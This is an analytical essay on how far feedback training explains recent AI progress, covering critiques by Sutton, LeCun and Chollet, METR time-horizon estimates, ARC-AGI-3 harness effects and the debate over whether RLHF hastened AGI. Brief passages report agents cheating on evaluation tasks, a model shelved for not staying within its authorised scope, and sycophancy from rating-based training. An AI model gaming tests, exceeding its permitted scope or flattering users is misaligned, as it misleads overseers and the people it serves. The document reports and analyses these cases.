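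Induction Labs, a small company, let a model find its own experience by exploring a computer terminal, according to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore*. The model reached up to five times as wide a variety of states as one with a fixed strategy. The company then used only this experience to train a model that simulates the terminal, and says that it outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on a held-out test. Predicting how a computer will respond to a command is the kind of prediction Sutton says language models lack. However, the figures are the company's own, and a terminal is far more orderly than the physical world. Li, a co-founder, complains that people still have to build the environments and checks for most reinforcement learning.

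Sutton and Khurram Javed, his former student, think this dependence on people is the real bottleneck. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so no training set can prepare an agent for everything it will meet. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. Someone would have to understand the problem before generating suitable artificial data, whereas the drone could learn from its own flights. When the interviewer pointed out that some self-driving cars learn mainly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers have to keep correcting the simulator. He would rather have the agent build its own simulator and correct it from experience.

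### Skill and the speed of learning

Chollet thinks intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills, so high scores after training on trillions of tokens don't impress him. Suppose two programs both solve 90% of a certain kind of puzzle, but one needed three worked examples and the other needed three million. The program that needed three is much more likely to solve a puzzle that nobody has prepared it for. Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, reports Chollet's view that language models are a dead end for AGI, and that OpenAI set progress back by five to ten years by drawing attention and money away from other approaches. Models now do much better on his ARC-AGI puzzles, which test efficient learning, than they did when he said this.

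Language models can learn some new tasks quickly from their context. Lin and colleagues found that a few examples in a prompt could make a base model follow instructions without any change to its weights. Whether this is efficient depends on whether pretraining is counted. The same question applies to LeCun's teenage driver, who practises for a few hours after sixteen years of watching things move. V-JEPA 2 needed only 62 hours of robot video, but it had already trained on a million hours of other video.

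Efficiency may matter less for a machine than for a person because, as Sutton points out, a developer can copy what one machine has learned into others. Even a machine that learns slowly then has to learn each skill only once. But copying doesn't help when there is too little data to learn the skill in the first place. If a new disease has forty known patients, a system that needs forty thousand won't have enough to learn from.

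### Weights that stop changing

Sutton's simplest complaint is that a language model's weights never change after training. People keep learning throughout their working lives, an ability researchers call continual learning, but a deployed model keeps new information only in its context or in saved notes. Notes can record a customer's address, but they are a poor way to store a skill that takes months of practice.

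Developers could keep updating the weights, but new training can damage old abilities because they share the same weights, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Ji and colleagues' experiment with film reviews showed how quickly a little new training can undo earlier training. Sutton says the problem is "totally curable" with an algorithm called continual backprop. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, that aims to build a network with a trillion weights that keeps learning on 20 watts of power, roughly what a brain uses.

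Researchers have made some progress with world models. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes work by Wang, LeCun and two colleagues on a model that adjusts while planning, for example when an object weighs less than expected. Teaching a large language model a new profession without making it forget an old one is a different problem.

A model that learned continually would also need a reward that is always reliable. Users' thumbs-up ratings would be a risky choice. OpenAI thinks they helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, and constant learning from them could make such a problem worse before anyone noticed.

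### What more feedback training could supply

Feedback training can already give a model goals, and it can also provide experience when developers have an environment that responds to the model's actions. Better environments would answer much of Sutton's criticism without a new architecture. Physical experience is harder to supply because robots are slow and break easily, but that problem would remain with any other kind of network.

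Abstract prediction needs a different training objective. A reward measures whether an action worked, while JEPA learns from everything predictable about the next image. Continual learning needs a way to update weights without losing old skills, which a better reward doesn't provide. Both go beyond RLHF and RLVR, so if general intelligence requires either, better rewards won't be enough, contrary to the weak path view. Neither obviously requires developers to give up transformers, though, and existing JEPA systems use them.

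A fair test of LeCun's programme would give a JEPA system and a system built on a language model the same video, the same robot data and similar amounts of computation, and allow reinforcement learning for both. If the JEPA system then learned to drive an unfamiliar vehicle in ten hours and the other still failed after a thousand, that would be strong evidence that language models are a poor foundation for physical skills. To support the detour view of AGI, the advantage would also have to appear in desk work, such as diagnosing a fault in a factory from its records. It would also have to persist after researchers added abstract prediction to the language model's training, because otherwise the fault would lie in the training objective rather than the architecture. V-JEPA 2's lead over Octo falls well short of this test, since the two systems learned from different data and Octo had no reinforcement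 learning.

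## What these systems have achieved, and how much feedback training explains

Language models passed several tests that had recently seemed far beyond their abilities, even as researchers argued about what the models lack. The results show that progress had not stalled by late 2026. They don't show how much of that progress came from preference training, because developers changed many other things at the same time.

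### How long a task can an agent finish?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI agents complete with a 50% success rate. The paper found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated in January that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes in 2023. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

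METR can't be more exact than that because estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. To find a horizon, METR fits a curve to an agent's results on tasks of different lengths and reads off the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. If the agent passes most of the longest tasks, that estimate depends on very few results. For example, if the set had only five tasks of about 20 hours, passing three instead of two would raise the agent's score on them from 40% to 60%, which could move the estimate from below 20 hours to above it.

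Estimates of shorter time horizons also change when the tasks are revised. METR's original figure for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), but the same model's figure on the revised tasks was 3 hours 34 minutes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats the human completion times, some of which are estimates or come from only a few attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if all the human times were off by as much as one person typically differs from another, so the trend is more reliable than any single value.

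The same proportional increase in time horizon is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes barely differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the growth between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025 was probably easy to achieve, and the growth since then was harder.

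### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of fixed puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to explore, work out the goal, and plan. People can solve all of the games. The best of the leading models scored about 0.5% at release.

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the new model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that presents the game to the model and controls what it can remember. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort.

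| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same trained model produced every score in the table. With no reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness, it scored 34 points higher than with maximum effort in the Standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

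Progress in mathematics was about as fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a set of research-level problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, and OpenAI reports 98% for Astra. Between the two results, Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but faulty problems can't explain most of the increase.

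### Which predicted limits fell

Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that AI systems might solve the games but would need far more actions than people. It tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. This weakens Chollet's case against language models, unless one also counts everything Astra learned in training.

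Sutton's claim that language models don't learn what will happen next also looks weaker. Astra wrote compact notes on each game's rules and used them to plan. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote a program for one game to check its predictions against what it observed.

LeCun never gave a length at which compounding errors would defeat a language model, so no time horizon can refute his formula. But even under the constant-failure-rate model that Ord later withdrew, extending the time horizon from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes to 16 hours requires a failure rate about 16 times lower. Developers achieved that in little more than a year, so the error rate was still falling.

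These results leave other objections unanswered. Astra's weights stayed fixed while it played, so it doesn't meet Voss's demand for a system that keeps learning by itself. None of the tests involves handling physical objects, which LeCun expects language models to fail at. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world often has neither. The scores count against the detour view only if the systems are still autoregressive transformers, which is hard to confirm because developers rarely publish the full design of their leading models.

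### Harder to check, harder to trust

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, came out on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added longer tasks and some that require judgement. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But models designed no new AI evaluations that METR's staff considered useful, and they graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

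Supporters of the weak path view can attribute this to a shortage of good rewards for judgement, while supporters of the detour view could say that the architecture can't produce judgement at all. The results fit both explanations, and telling them apart would require a better reward for this kind of work.

Success also varies a lot within AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

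A 50% success rate is too low for most work that nobody will check. GPT-5's original estimated time horizon fell from 2 hours 17 minutes to 25 minutes when METR required 80% success. The 50% rate is also an average across tasks, and the model's reliability varies from one task to another. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

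Horizons look even shorter on everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well might be up to ten times faster. Even with a tenfold adjustment, the extrapolated horizons would be three to four times as long as Naam's estimates.

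Scores also depend on how evaluators count reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to find runs in which an agent cheated, then rescores them. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 runs on tasks of a certain length, and 15 of those passes involved cheating. Its success rate is 60% if the cheating counts as success, 45% if it counts as failure, and 53% if METR leaves those runs out. Tasks of that length would be beyond the agent's 50% horizon only if cheating counts as failure.

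More capable models don't necessarily keep to their instructions. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model. Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Preference training is supposed to teach this restraint, so the decision suggests that OpenAI's training had not done so reliably. The failure alone doesn't show whether the reward, the data or the architecture was at fault.

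### Which part did the work?

OpenAI credits Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't say how much each contributed. METR's original paper attributes longer time horizons mainly to models being more reliable and adapting better to their mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Several kinds of training could have produced these changes in behaviour.

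Horizons have grown faster since 2024, when developers began using checked rewards (RLVR) to train models to reason. That timing suggests RLVR contributed, as does the fact that the gains are clearest in coding and mathematics, where checks are easy to build. But developers also built larger models and better tools during those years.

If growth in reinforcement learning did cause the acceleration, part of it can't last. Suppose a developer spends 1% of its training computation on reinforcement learning. Raising that share to half multiplies the amount of reinforcement learning by 99 but only doubles the total computation. Another 99-fold increase would multiply the new total by about 50.

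Developers publish little about how they divide their computation. OpenAI said in 2022 that InstructGPT's training used less than 2% as much computation as pretraining. Anthropic gave METR much more detail in 2026. According to a German translation of METR's report, uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, the data METR saw included figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the computation used in each area. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

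The findings METR could publish concern a different cause, researchers' use of AI in their work. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that about 80% of the speed-up came from this use of AI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up. Neither explanation shows which stage of training the researchers improved.

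Even with full data, there might be no single right way to divide the credit. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled its score. If the tripling applies to Sol's 7.8% score in the Standard harness, the four results look like this.

| Model | Standard harness | With the added memory features |
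|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 23% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The estimate for Sol is rough, since OpenAI and ARC Prize may have tested different games. The gap between the lowest and highest scores is 92 points. The model accounts for 55 of those points if we change it before the harness, and 77 if we change it after. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the memory features added more points to the stronger model's score. The effects of preference training and RLVR could depend on each other in the same way.

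### An experiment to isolate preference training

Published comparisons only partly show how much feedback training explains. RLHF hardly changed GPT-4's average exam score, and the last stage of R1's training, which included preference rewards, raised its AIME accuracy by less than two points. The pass@k studies compare trained models with their base versions, but they test RLVR rather than RLHF.

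Comparing two OpenAI models from 2022 comes close to isolating the effect of RLHF. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning that included answers people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning on a reward model. Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, described the differences between them as real but modest in the comments on his post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Other commenters pointed out that the newer model might also have had different training data. Because people's ratings had shaped both models, the comparison measures the effect of adding reinforcement learning but not the effect of the ratings themselves.

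A cleaner ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient to measure its effect, would start from a single base model and give every copy the same supervised fine-tuning. The developer would then give one copy preference training, another RLVR, a third both and a fourth neither. A fifth would learn to imitate the answers labellers preferred, without reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning examples would have to come from people or from models without preference training, because a model can pick up preferences by imitation. The reward for RLVR would have to come only from exact checks, since a language model scoring answers against a rubric would reintroduce preferences.

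Researchers would then give each version the prompts and harness that suit it best, and thousands of attempts at each problem. If the version with only preference training solved problems that the untrained version never solved, the strong path view would gain its first direct support. If it did better only on single attempts, the gain would be elicitation. The version with both kinds of training might also beat the one with RLVR alone, for example because preference training made its early answers clear enough for RLVR to improve. Preference training would then help explain today's results even if it added no ability by itself.

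A university could do this with a small open model, although the result might not hold for a much larger one. For a leading model, the developer would have to pay for several rounds of post-training, and most of the resulting models would be worse products.

### Did RLHF bring powerful AI closer?

RLHF might also have hastened AGI by making models worth paying for, even without making them more capable. In January 2023, Christiano argued that this effect was small because RLHF mattered little to developers' income at that point, imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and someone else would have developed RLHF anyway. He also argued that holding it back would have led people to underestimate the models for longer, making the eventual change more abrupt. In a later footnote, he guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

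Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, found this baffling so soon after the success of ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's effect on the industry was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, released when the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

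Habryka and Christiano were closer than they had seemed once they compared numbers. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected much of the new money to go directly into AGI research. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make its share at least 4 to 8 weeks. All of these figures are guesses, and they depend on what would have happened without RLHF.

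Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, soon became a possible test of how much RLHF matters. Habryka, relying on Gwern's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, considered its behaviour bad enough to make it commercially unviable. Others blamed poor training data. Sydney repeated itself noticeably, but text-davinci-002, which was trained without reinforcement learning, did not. One commenter suggested that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but more to prevent its bad ones. If so, it could matter a great deal to a company worried about its reputation while hardly changing the model's average test score.

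By November 2026, Christiano was predicting very rapid progress and calling for a pause, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. This doesn't contradict his earlier estimate, which was about how much RLHF had changed the date of powerful AI, not how soon it would arrive.

Habryka's argument requires only that RLHF made models easier to use, which fits the evidence that it elicits abilities they already had. But the extra money brought AGI closer only if language models can lead to it, and if Chollet is right that they can't, the money delayed AGI.
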